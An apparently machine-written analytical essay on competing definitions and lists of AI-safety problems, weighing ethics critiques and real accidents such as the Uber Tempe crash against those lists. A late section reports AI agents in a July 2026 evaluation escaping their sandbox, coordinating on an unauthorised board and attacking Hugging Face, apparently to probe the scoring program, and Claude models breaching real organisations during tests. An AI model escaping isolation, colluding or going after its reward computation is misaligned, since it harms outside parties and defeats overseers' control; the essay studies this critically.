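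Some definitions of safety cover a wide range of victims, but only harm caused in certain ways. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. This definition does not cover the harm done when an employer deliberately uses software to push down wages, because that harm is intended.

### What a technical agenda can settle

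Some critics care more about the kind of research a problem list calls for than about which harms it includes. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a one-page editorial in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit AI's current and potential dangers. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson is a former acting director of the White House science office. They noted that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

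Their argument, as summarised in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from an American research institute, is that the technical agenda leaves open what companies should be accountable for and how society should govern such a powerful technology. These questions arise as much for a chatbot that helps someone build a weapon as for one that discriminates, so the argument does not put present harms ahead of future ones. Lazar also helped to organise a meeting at Stanford in November 2023 that, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability.

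The word "only" is hard to defend in full. Removing dangerous biological details from a model's training data may reduce a risk whatever the surrounding institutions are like, although somebody has to decide to do it. The weaker claim that technical work is not enough has wide support. The 2025 Singapore document makes this claim before limiting itself to technical research. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore document, goes further in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, writing that safety is not a property of a model and calling it a "pervasive mistake" to conflate safety with alignment. List writers and their critics may therefore agree about what safety requires and still disagree about what a research list should contain.

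Data & Society's reading list also includes an argument by Heidy Khlaaf, who criticises comparisons between AI and nuclear energy. She argues that if society cannot prevent algorithmic discrimination now, it is poorly prepared to trace and control larger risks. This gives even someone who cares only about catastrophes a reason to study present harm, though the strength of that reason depends on the case. Regulators who learn to investigate a biased benefits system may well learn how to inspect a powerful company, but they will learn little about detecting a model that hides its abilities.

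### Harm that continues under a "safe" label

In "AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic" (2024), Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, argues that a narrow definition of safety can make the harms it leaves out look acceptable. He was responding to the summits and government institutes of late 2023. He finds that "safety" in their documents mostly means that software works as expected, resists attackers and causes nothing visibly undesirable.

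Deepak P. gives the example of a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons connected with her gender or race. The software may have no bug in the ordinary sense, and no hacker was involved. The harm is also hard to see, because the applicant has to prove discrimination and the system may give no reason for its decision. Deepak P. asks for openness about the code, the training data, the system's objectives and the grounds for each decision. Without this, he argues, developers could use the name "safe AI" to sell racist policing software or wage-setting systems built for a platform's profit.

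The applicant's case does not show that safety researchers need a new definition, because Deepak P. himself calls it a failure of alignment, which is on nearly every safety list. If the company did not intend to discriminate, the harm also fits the 2016 definition of an accident. In the wage-setting case, however, a system that pays drivers as little as possible may be doing what its owner wants. His worry about labels applies to both cases, since a certificate that a system resists hackers could reassure buyers about things nobody had checked.

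His evidence that the narrow meaning has already influenced the law is weaker. He compares the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which referred to the safety of people, with a European Parliament press release from December 2023, which referred to ensuring that AI is safe. The two documents have different purposes, so the change of wording does not show that legislators gave people less protection.

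### Where the field's ideas came from

Other critics attribute the narrow scope to the field's history. In 2024, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and founder of the research institute DAIR, and Émile P. Torres published a paper on the movements behind the drive to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Effective Altruism tries to find where money and effort do the most good, and longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in such choices. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race by controlling who has children.

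*The TESCREAL Bundle*, as DAIR presents it, is about why people want to build general intelligence. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, apply it to the scope of AI safety. They argue that AI safety leaves out racism as a problem because the field inherited a conception of intelligence that people once used to rank human worth.

This is a claim about the lists' origins. Whether it is true does not determine whether the listed problems belong there or whether the lists have serious gaps. For example, whether a model can learn to deceive its supervisors does not depend on the beliefs of whoever first asked. But the history can suggest where to look for gaps, because people with similar backgrounds and funders may share assumptions.

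The lineage also fits some lists better than others. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and write that the 2016 list turned their concerns into a technical agenda. But the 2016 list was deliberately written to avoid extreme scenarios, and Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns poorly explain the sections on inequality in the 2024 list.

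According to TIME, Gebru and Torres also argue that these ideologies affect what their followers are willing to tolerate. If so, the effect should show in how a list ranks harms. The importance scale in the 2021 list is a possible example, because it gives no weight to harm that never becomes catastrophic. A critic can object to that scale directly, and that objection is easier to check than a claim about the history of ideas.

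### The case for a narrow list

The simplest defence of a narrow list is that fields specialise. A malaria research agenda can omit road accidents without implying that they are unimportant. Fairness researchers already have places to publish. Deepak P. lists four conferences on the social side of computing, including FAccT and AIES, and three journals, one of which is more than 30 years old. He does so to show that scholars were working on the social good long before governments took up "AI safety". A defender of a narrow list can cite the same venues to argue that discrimination is already studied elsewhere.

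Defenders also appeal to the size of the stakes. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, who called the replacement of humans by digital intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". They also quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

Such remarks rely on a calculation of expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If the chance of extinction were one in 1,000, the expected loss among the roughly eight billion people alive would be eight million deaths, not counting people not yet born. Few present-day harms from AI come near that figure. The case for working on the danger is stronger if it is also neglected.

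The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and a critic who puts it at one in a billion gets an expected loss of eight deaths. Silva and Oduro object to the other factor, the size of the loss. They argue that the answer depends on who decides what counts as a catastrophe, and that the accumulated effects of racism on Black people are catastrophic by any reasonable standard. A reader can accept Hinton's ranking and still call discrimination a safety problem, because the calculation is about which problem to tackle first. It can justify a list that openly covers only extreme risks, but not a claim that other harms have nothing to do with safety.

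Another, practical defence is that a list containing everything does not help a student choose. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint, which they call the Scoping Argument, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be too general for an engineer to act on when designing or training a model. This is a good reason to leave such calls out of a list of machine-learning projects. It is a weaker reason for a government or foundation to leave them out, because it can also pay for interviews, legal research or inspections. Safety problems can be vague too. "Power aversion", an entry in the 2022 ranking of safety problems, needed a great deal of work before anyone could test for it.

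Researchers who want to study only extinction could use a narrower name, as Critch and Krueger did when they put "existential safety" in the title of ARCHES. One commenter on *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, a post on a forum for safety researchers, distinguishes "AI X-Safety" from "AI Safety". The commenter writes that people who work on all kinds of AI safety will naturally use the broad name, so the attempt to reserve it for extinction seems "a bit doomed".

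Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. Their case for this stronger conclusion is less convincing. A clear name would remove much of the confusion they describe, since a minister who consulted a specialist in existential safety would know that the advice was about one kind of harm.

### The authority of the word

Critics answer that the comparison with malaria fails because "safety" is also a word that governments and companies act on. When Lazar and Nelson wrote in 2023, Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most general AI models and was planning an AI safety summit. If a field calls itself "AI safety" but studies only some harms, officials may believe that funding it protects against all of them. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) describes a well-funded and well-connected community that increasingly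 sets the terms of public debate. Brian Chen is policy director of Data & Society, so he writes as a participant in the dispute.

The frameworks that the leading AI developers publish are more concrete evidence. They list the abilities in a new model that would require the developer to add safeguards. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discrimination. Under those frameworks, a model that performed much worse for Black users in housing or employment would not set off any of the required steps. The two exceptions they name are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

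A company may address discrimination under another policy, so its absence from the framework does not prove neglect. But the framework sets out when the company must act, and a harm it omits lacks that protection. The two exceptions also weaken the claim that discrimination is too vague for such rules.

The argument about authority is strongest against documents that advise governments. A student can read several specialised lists, but an official who receives a "consensus on AI safety" has less reason to suspect that other documents cover important harms it omits. The Singapore documents state their limits, which partly answers this objection, but somebody summarising them for a minister could easily leave those limits out.

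### The worry about absorption

Some ethics researchers fear that their work would lose its purpose under the label "safety", even if the label brings money and attention. Chen warns that activists who campaign for "safe AI" may find that they can ask only for audits, evaluations and risk reports. They would then have no way to question the collection of personal data or the weakening of workers' power, which he regards as the sources of AI's profits.

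He draws a parallel with the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American prisons. President Truman's administration promised Black Americans a right to safety, which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence" such as attacks by white mobs. Murakawa argues that this definition made violence by the police and courts look legitimate so long as it followed procedure. Reform then meant modernising the police, and the prisons grew.

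The parallel shows that a demand for safety can narrow a political cause, but not that AI will follow the same course. Fairness research also became technical, even though it wasn't labelled "safety". Andrus and colleagues describe how much of it turned fairness into a mathematical condition on a model. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", which is on Data & Society's reading list, describes five traps that fairness researchers fall into when they ignore the society around the software. Keeping ethics separate from safety would therefore not be enough to protect it from the fate Chen describes.

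Silva and Oduro counted published papers and found that safety research almost never mentions race. They similarly warn that readers may take this finding as a case for "absorbing race research into safety on safety's existing terms". If those terms are scores on automated tests, a safety team could add a test for racial bias and improve the score without speaking to anyone the system had harmed.

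This complicates the advice of Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A merged team could bring expertise on discrimination into decisions about releasing a model, but it could also leave the ethics researchers as a minority whose colleagues do not accept their methods as a source of evidence. The outcome would depend on who leads the team, what evidence it accepts and whether it can recommend against a release.

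### Two questions about a missing item

None of these definitions tells a reader what to make of a particular gap in a particular list. The two questions below do not come from any of the works discussed here, but they separate the main kinds of disagreement:

1. Does the missing item fall under the list's stated definition or purpose?
2. Would including it change the account of a problem already on the list, such as its causes, how to measure it or how to solve it?

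If a missing item falls under a list's definition of safety, leaving it out is an omission by the list's own standard. If it falls outside the definition but would change the account of a listed problem, the list covers that problem incompletely, which is a reason to include the item without changing the definition. If neither is true, the remaining disagreement is about how to define safety, not how serious the harm is.

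**Unfair treatment of dialect speakers.** Silva and Oduro cite research showing that toxicity filters, methods for removing abusive language and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. For instance, a filter may block a friendly message because it misclassifies the dialect as abuse. This is unintended harm from a design fault, so it fits the 2016 definition. It also fits the 2024 definition. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects to calling foreseeable malfunctions "unintended", and developers can now foresee this one. But a developer can foresee a harm without intending it, so a defender of the 2016 list could not use that objection to exclude the case.

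Treating unequal error rates across dialects as a safety problem would change how researchers measure a safeguard. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages in standard English and 5% in African American English, and one message in ten is in African American English. The overall error rate is only 1.4%, which hides the fivefold difference. Only a list confined to extinction, such as ARCHES, has a good reason to leave this harm out, and even then the difference matters to anyone who proposes such filters as a safeguard.

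Low pay for data workers is not the behaviour of an AI system, so it falls outside the 2016 definition. It probably also falls outside the 2024 definition, because the company setting the wage planned it. The Safety Conception would include it as a harm of development.

Whether low pay belongs in an account of a listed safety problem depends on the facts. Anwar and colleagues list the fallible judgements of crowdworkers as a problem. If low pay makes crowdworkers hurry and make more mistakes, it is one cause of that problem, and an account that omits it is incomplete. But this argument supports higher pay only as a means to better labels. It would not apply to a badly paid worker who labelled every item correctly, even though the pay would still be unfair. A critic who objects to the unfairness itself is disputing how these lists define safety.

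**Data-centre emissions.** *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting about openness and safety in AI, raises the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. Exhaust and collisions both kill people, but crash tests do not measure exhaust. The answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary and which parts of its surroundings one counts.

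Emissions fall outside the 2016 definition because they come from running the computers, not from a fault in what the program does. Whether they fall under the 2024 definition depends on whether a side effect that a company expects and accepts counts as "unplanned". They would fit most easily within safety science, since Fearnley and Habli's baseline includes harm to the environment. For most of the lists, the disagreement over emissions is one of definition, because including them would hardly change the account of any listed problem. Electricity use does not explain why a model satisfies its objective in unintended ways, although it would add to the cost of a safeguard that needed much more computing.

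**Police use of face recognition.** When the software matches an innocent person to a suspect's photograph because its training data contained too few faces like hers, the harm is an accident in the 2016 sense. The Singapore documents exclude it because they leave out narrow systems. Including it would also change the account of reliability, because each police force decides how close a match must be before acting on it, so the same model can be tolerably safe in one force and dangerous in another.

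When the software correctly picks out people at a lawful protest, it has worked as designed, and better accuracy makes the harm worse. The 2016 definition does not cover this. The Safety Conception covers the loss of privacy, but not whether the police should have such power at all, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat as a question of legitimacy. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses a dispute between the American Civil Liberties Union and Amazon Web Services to show how vague "safety" is, and it rejects the separation of safety from legitimacy. It holds that every technological system is political, and that keeping one safe for everyone it affects requires citizens to take part in decisions about it. On that view, the residents' right to refuse the cameras is part of safety. A writer of the 2016 list could agree that the residents should have that right and still see no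 reason to include it among problems for machine-learning researchers.

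## Real failures set against the lists' categories

Critics can test a safety list against real accidents without first settling the argument about definitions. They can take a failure, find the closest problem on the list, and see how much of the failure that problem accounts for. Raji and Dobbe (2020), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, did this with the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues, matching each of three of its five problems (safe exploration, negative side effects and scalable oversight) to real cases.

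Raji and Dobbe presented their paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, although the online preprint is dated 2023. Their criticism applies directly only to the 2016 list, because the 2021 and 2024 lists and the Singapore documents did not exist yet.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Raji and Dobbe's first case concerns safe exploration (learning by trial without disaster). On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

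The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 miles an hour, the car covered about 110 metres in that time. The software tracked her until the end but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the braking system could no longer respond within its design limits, and Uber had left emergency braking to the operator. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

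Safe exploration accounts for part of this. Developers cannot learn everything about an unfinished driving system in a simulator, and on a real street its mistakes can kill. Amodei and colleagues suggested having a person check risky actions, but warned that an agent might act too often or too fast for anyone to judge. In Tempe, though, the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and the NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

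Another of the five problems, distributional shift, in which a model meets conditions unlike those it learned from, fits the software's part in the crash better. The car met a person crossing away from a crosswalk and handled her badly, which resembles this problem more than trying out manoeuvres to see what would happen. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model in unfamiliar conditions to recognise that it was performing badly and then act cautiously or ask for help, though they noted that there may be no time to ask. Raji and Dobbe did not discuss distributional shift, so their comparison understates how much of the crash the 2016 vocabulary can describe.

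Much of what the investigators found still fits none of the five problems. Uber deactivated the built-in collision warning and automatic braking in the Volvo it had modified, without fully replacing them. Its testing division also lacked adequate procedures for assessing risk, staff with a background in safety management, and effective supervision of its operators. Arizona's transport department supervised the testing too loosely. The NTSB made six recommendations to federal and state bodies and to Uber. All of them concern safety plans, outside review or management, and none concerns improving the software's recognition of pedestrians.

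Raji and Dobbe overstate their case when they call Uber's safety culture the official cause. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The board treated Uber's poor safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came closer to Raji and Dobbe's view when he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the organisation.

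### Tesla's Autopilot in Florida

Raji and Dobbe also use a fatal Tesla crash from 2016 as a case of safe exploration. Joshua Brown was travelling on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on, which controls the car while the driver is supposed to supervise. His car hit the side of a truck that was turning left.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. Raji and Dobbe leave out the truck driver, which makes the crash look more like a failure of automation alone. But the investigators also named Tesla's design as a contributing factor. According to Good Morning America, Sumwalt told reporters that the system "gave far too much leeway to the driver to divert his attention" and that Tesla had allowed its use outside the environment it was designed for.

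Safe exploration hardly applies here, because Brown was using a product on general sale. Distributional shift again fits better, since the system was operating in conditions its designers had not intended. Researchers who work on that problem try to build models that cope with unfamiliar conditions or at least recognise them. Tesla could more simply have stopped Autopilot from switching on outside the roads it was designed for. That would have protected drivers however badly the model handled other roads.

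Raji and Dobbe picked their own cases, so they may have chosen convenient ones. A later crash at Delray Beach, also in Florida, provides a small check. Another Tesla driver died when his car went under a truck, and the NTSB again cited a truck driver who failed to yield, a car driver who relied too much on automation, and a company that had not restricted the system to suitable conditions. A list of unsolved technical problems does little to explain why that last weakness was still there after investigators had identified it in the first crash.

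### Harm done before a model runs

Raji and Dobbe's examples of negative side effects come from the process of building models. One is the Netflix Prize, a contest begun in 2006 to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix gave contestants millions of customer ratings with the names removed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed they could identify some customers by comparing those ratings with public film reviews. Raji and Dobbe's other example is the burden that building models places on people, including those who label the data.

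In the 2016 list, a side effect is something a system disrupts because its objective ignores it. That describes the contest fairly well if the "system" includes the company: Netflix rewarded accurate predictions, and the scoring took no account of privacy. But the methods that Amodei and colleagues propose apply only to an agent's own actions. One of them subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

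penalty = difference between the world after the agent acts and the world if it had stayed passive

Suppose an engineer applied this penalty to a film recommender trained on the contest data. Netflix released the ratings before the model recommended anything, so the loss of privacy exists in both worlds being compared and adds nothing to the penalty, however serious the harm. The same is true of a data worker's distress at the material she labelled.

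Even a perfect version of this method would therefore miss both harms. But both fall outside the list's stated scope, so they are not clear omissions by its own standard. Raji and Dobbe ask safety researchers to define their subject more broadly, so that it includes the harm done in producing a system.

### Watson at M. D. Anderson

Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight, the problem of training a system whose work takes a lot of time or money to judge, with IBM's Watson at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The hospital spent $62 million over five years on a system meant to advise doctors on cancer treatment, then ended the project without using the system clinically.

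The category describes a real obstacle. A specialist may need a long time to decide whether a recommendation suits a particular patient, so a hospital cannot ask its specialists to check every training example. Amodei and colleagues suggest giving the system a small number of careful judgements and teaching it to predict the rest from signals that are easier to collect. If the method worked, a developer could build a medical adviser using much less of doctors' time.

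It would not tell the developer which doctors to ask, make the software work with a hospital's records, or persuade doctors to consult the software. Specialists at a rich cancer centre may prefer treatments that other hospitals cannot provide, so a system that copied them perfectly would give poor advice elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues assume that a correct judgement exists and is hard to obtain, but in medicine people may also disagree about whose judgement is correct.

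This case is the weakest of the cases as evidence about safety. The hospital lost a great deal of money, but the system never reached routine care, so it had little chance to injure anyone. The project is better evidence that an AI system can fail for reasons unrelated to its training.

### How far these cases go

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the existing vocabulary captures a range of the problems that arise when organisations deploy AI, but that a fuller account needs a sociotechnical framing. They also conclude that researchers need this framing to understand how both AI systems and their safety mechanisms fail and succeed. This last conclusion applies particularly well to Tempe, where the human operator was the safety mechanism.

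A few cases are enough to support these conclusions, because one good example can show that a vocabulary leaves something out, but they cannot show how often that happens. To estimate the frequency, a researcher would have to draw incidents from a database by a fixed rule and have several people classify each one independently. Raji and Dobbe chose their cases themselves and gave none for two of the five problems, reward hacking and distributional shift. None of their cases involves the kind of general-purpose model that the newest lists cover.

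The accidents also do not prove that Amodei and colleagues made a mistake. In the 2016 list, they write that methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful attention to how each deployed system might fail. The accidents are a stronger objection to a company or official who treats progress on the five problems as enough for safety.

### Reliable parts and safe systems

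The crash investigators were doing what engineers in other industries call system safety, the discipline of managing hazards across a whole system and its life cycle, including the managers, operators and rules as well as the machinery. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied it to the first full International AI Safety Report in his response, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. The report appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

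Dobbe mainly objects that the report confuses safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, which engineers can test in isolation, but its safety depends on what surrounds it. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A system can work as designed and still do harm, as with face recognition, and a good system can stay safe when its parts make errors. Weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots receive fresh measurements during the flight and are trained to respond to sudden changes.

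The Tempe crash illustrates both halves of the argument, because Herzberg might have been saved by better software or by a brake that worked when the software failed. Uber was testing experimental software, so everyone expected it to make mistakes. The NTSB reasoned that the danger from such mistakes depended on the layers of protection around the software, and that Uber had removed one by turning off Volvo's braking system.

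Dobbe makes the same point about the report's definitions. The report's glossary defines a "system" as one or more models combined with components such as a user interface or content filters. This leaves out the person using the system and the instructions that person follows. Someone who starts from this definition will look for remedies in the model and its filters, and may overlook staff training or a ban on certain uses.

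Dobbe also worries about what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. A bridge builder is limited by the strength of steel, but programmers can always add more code, and they tend to patch a faulty design when they should reconsider it. He regards large language models as an extreme case, because their developers do not understand how they work and add filters and further training afterwards. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that people who run dangerous processes should often choose simpler software built for one purpose.

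The conclusion is too strong as a general rule. It follows from his argument that nobody can certify a model as safe for every use, since nobody can examine every use. But a developer can still establish that a model is unsafe for nearly every use, for instance because it ignores instructions to stop. Tests can therefore rule out a model even if they can never fully assure its safety. The advice about dangerous processes is easier to accept, and a hospital or power company could follow it without settling the argument about the word "safe".

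Dobbe also objects that the report does not discuss whether its list of risks is complete or how its writers decided which risks to include. If he is right, readers cannot tell whether a missing risk was considered and rejected or never came up. That would matter beyond the report, because the Singapore committees used it as a starting point. But poor documentation does not show that the risks were chosen badly. The list is already broad, and Dobbe moves on to the technical framing of risks without identifying a major one that the report missed.

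He also acknowledges that the report's chapter on managing risk begins by recommending system safety, but he objects that the recommendation is missing from the executive summary, where most officials would see it.

### Lessons from older disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to disasters that did not involve AI. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, and AUC ("area under the curve") is a common score for a model's accuracy. The paper describes six organisational habits that preceded these disasters and argues that AI companies have them too.

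| Habit | Earlier cases | What Kroll and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger space shuttle, Three Mile Island | Companies treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Talk of an "AI race" and short product cycles |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies sideline research on harms |
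| Trust in safe parts | Chernobyl | Companies rely on filters instead of governing the whole system |
| Passing responsibility down | Air France flight 447, the Uber crash | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

Boeing argued to regulators that a new flight-control subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version had important differences, which pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal crashes followed. A company makes a similar inference when it cites a model's good score in one setting as evidence of how the model will perform in another.

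At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's own test showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank changed the model's assumptions, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. Better measurement would not have helped, because the bank overruled a warning that was correct. This is a problem for any list made up mostly of things to measure.

Kroll and colleagues call the operator in Tempe a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who is blamed for a failure they only partly controlled. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. The term is fair with respect to Uber's decisions, because people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs them to intervene. But the NTSB also found that the operator could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. In system safety, a person's mistake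 and a design that makes the mistake likely can both be causes.

One of their AI examples is especially useful for judging the 2016 list. American health-care providers used a model to find patients who needed extra care, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had worried about bias but still failed to see that cost was a poor measure of need.

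This is a wrong objective in the 2016 list's sense. Amodei and colleagues describe objectives that lead to harm even if a system learns them perfectly, and this system would still have been biased if it had predicted cost perfectly. One of the best-known cases of algorithmic discrimination therefore fits a category that safety researchers already had, and they could have used it as an example alongside the cleaning robot. But the category does not give engineers the knowledge of American health care they would need to foresee the problem.

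Kroll and colleagues only partly address a weakness in the comparison with past disasters. They start with organisations that had a catastrophe and look back for bad habits. Many organisations rush their work and dislike bad news without ever having a catastrophe, so a study of disasters alone cannot show how much these habits raise the risk. Kroll and colleagues do admit that the absence of accidents proves little. They also say that researchers have seldom tested whether remedies such as better documentation and more diverse teams make systems safer.

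Kroll and colleagues give one example of a technology industry that changed its habits. Large internet companies decide in advance how much downtime they will accept from a service, and delay new features once the service exceeds that limit. Managers can override the rule, but companies deliberately make this difficult. Kroll and colleagues present the practice as evidence that software companies can bind themselves when they have their own reasons to care. An outage costs the company money immediately, while harm to someone who is not a customer may cost it nothing. In that case, they think the pressure has to come from outside, for instance through regulation.

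They recommend using Leveson's accident model, STAMP. An analyst first decides which losses are unacceptable, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. The analyst then searches the diagram for ways the system could reach a dangerous state and redesigns the system to prevent them. In the Tempe case, the diagram would include the operator's control of the brakes and Uber's control of the operator. A camera in the car was filming her, so an analyst would ask who at Uber watched the recordings and how soon.

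Kroll and colleagues leave open whether the method works for AI. Engineers specify ordinary software step by step, but a model learns its behaviour from examples, so there may be no specification to put in the diagram. They also fear that describing a social injustice as an engineering "loss" would leave out much of what activists want people to understand about it, and that a company might treat a completed analysis as proof of safety.

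### AI agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026, failures came to light that involved the most capable general-purpose models and that nobody had selected to support an argument. Intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the test of hacking ability in which the agents had been taking part.

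METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

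The 2016 list anticipated much of this. Under reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues point out that some computer has to calculate an agent's reward, and that an agent with enough freedom of action could interfere with the calculation. They suggest isolating the agent from its reward in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) and setting trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that raise an alarm when an agent exploits them. In 2016 this was mostly speculation based on toy examples and video games. Ten years later, hundreds of agents left a supposedly closed environment, apparently to study the scoring. A researcher who knew the category would have known what to watch for, although trying to understand a scoring program is not the same as tampering with it.

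The list does not cover the cooperation between agents, and its examples mostly involve one robot and its designer. The 2024 technical list by Anwar and colleagues does include the problem that agents which are safe alone may be unsafe together. Kroll and colleagues, writing as critics, raise the same concern when they warn against inferring that a system is safe because its parts are.

The critics' approach explains other parts of the incident better. OpenAI wrongly believed that the agents were isolated, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. In Leveson's model, OpenAI was the controller and was not getting the information it needed. Solving reward hacking would have removed the agents' apparent reason to attack, but OpenAI still would not have known that its barriers had failed.

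Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July points more to organisational failure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of the company's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. When people ask a model to break into a practice target and the set-up lets it reach a real company, the model may be doing roughly what they asked. Each breach was also a failure of the model to the extent that the model had signs the target was real and carried on anyway.

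Each side's account is incomplete without the other's. An agent that looks for ways around its restrictions is dangerous mainly when those restrictions have holes, and a hole in a test environment matters much less if the model does not look for it. System safety already allows for operators who take short cuts, so it can treat an AI agent as something like an unreliable employee. But Kroll and colleagues reject the question of risk "from AI" as a distraction from the wider system. That makes it harder to explain why these tests were more hazardous than tests of ordinary software, so the agents need to be studied as well.

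The incidents support the critics' method more than their complaint about coverage. The victim organisations had not agreed to take part in any test, much as Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's. But safety lists have long included computer intrusion, and a company could fix every test environment and still run a discriminatory hiring model or underpay its data workers.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These were management decisions of the kind the NTSB had asked Uber to make, and the companies made them after outsiders had been harmed. Under the rule that internet companies apply to downtime, OpenAI and Anthropic would have decided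 in advance which events required them to stop.

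## What counts of published papers show

Three pairs of researchers have counted published papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One pair found that safety research covers a wide range of present-day problems. Another found that safety and ethics researchers rarely work together, and the third found that safety papers almost never mention race.

All three pairs counted papers, not entries in safety problem lists. A list names problems that its writers want people to study, so a listed problem may have hardly any papers. Hendrycks and colleagues even counted neglect in a problem's favor in their 2021 list. Researchers may also publish thousands of papers on a topic that appears in no list. A paper count can therefore show what a field works on, but it cannot show by itself that a list has a gap.

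### Eight kinds of risk in 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, set out to test the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential threats such as human extinction. They worried that this idea drives away people who care about safety but doubt predictions of extinction. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh, who also co-wrote the 2024 list, adds that the idea may make lawmakers wary because it sounds like science fiction.

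On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of research literature, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". A paper also had to contain a term connected with designing, deploying, operating or removing a system, but these terms included words as common as "model" and "data". The search returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential papers, including the 2016 list. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383.

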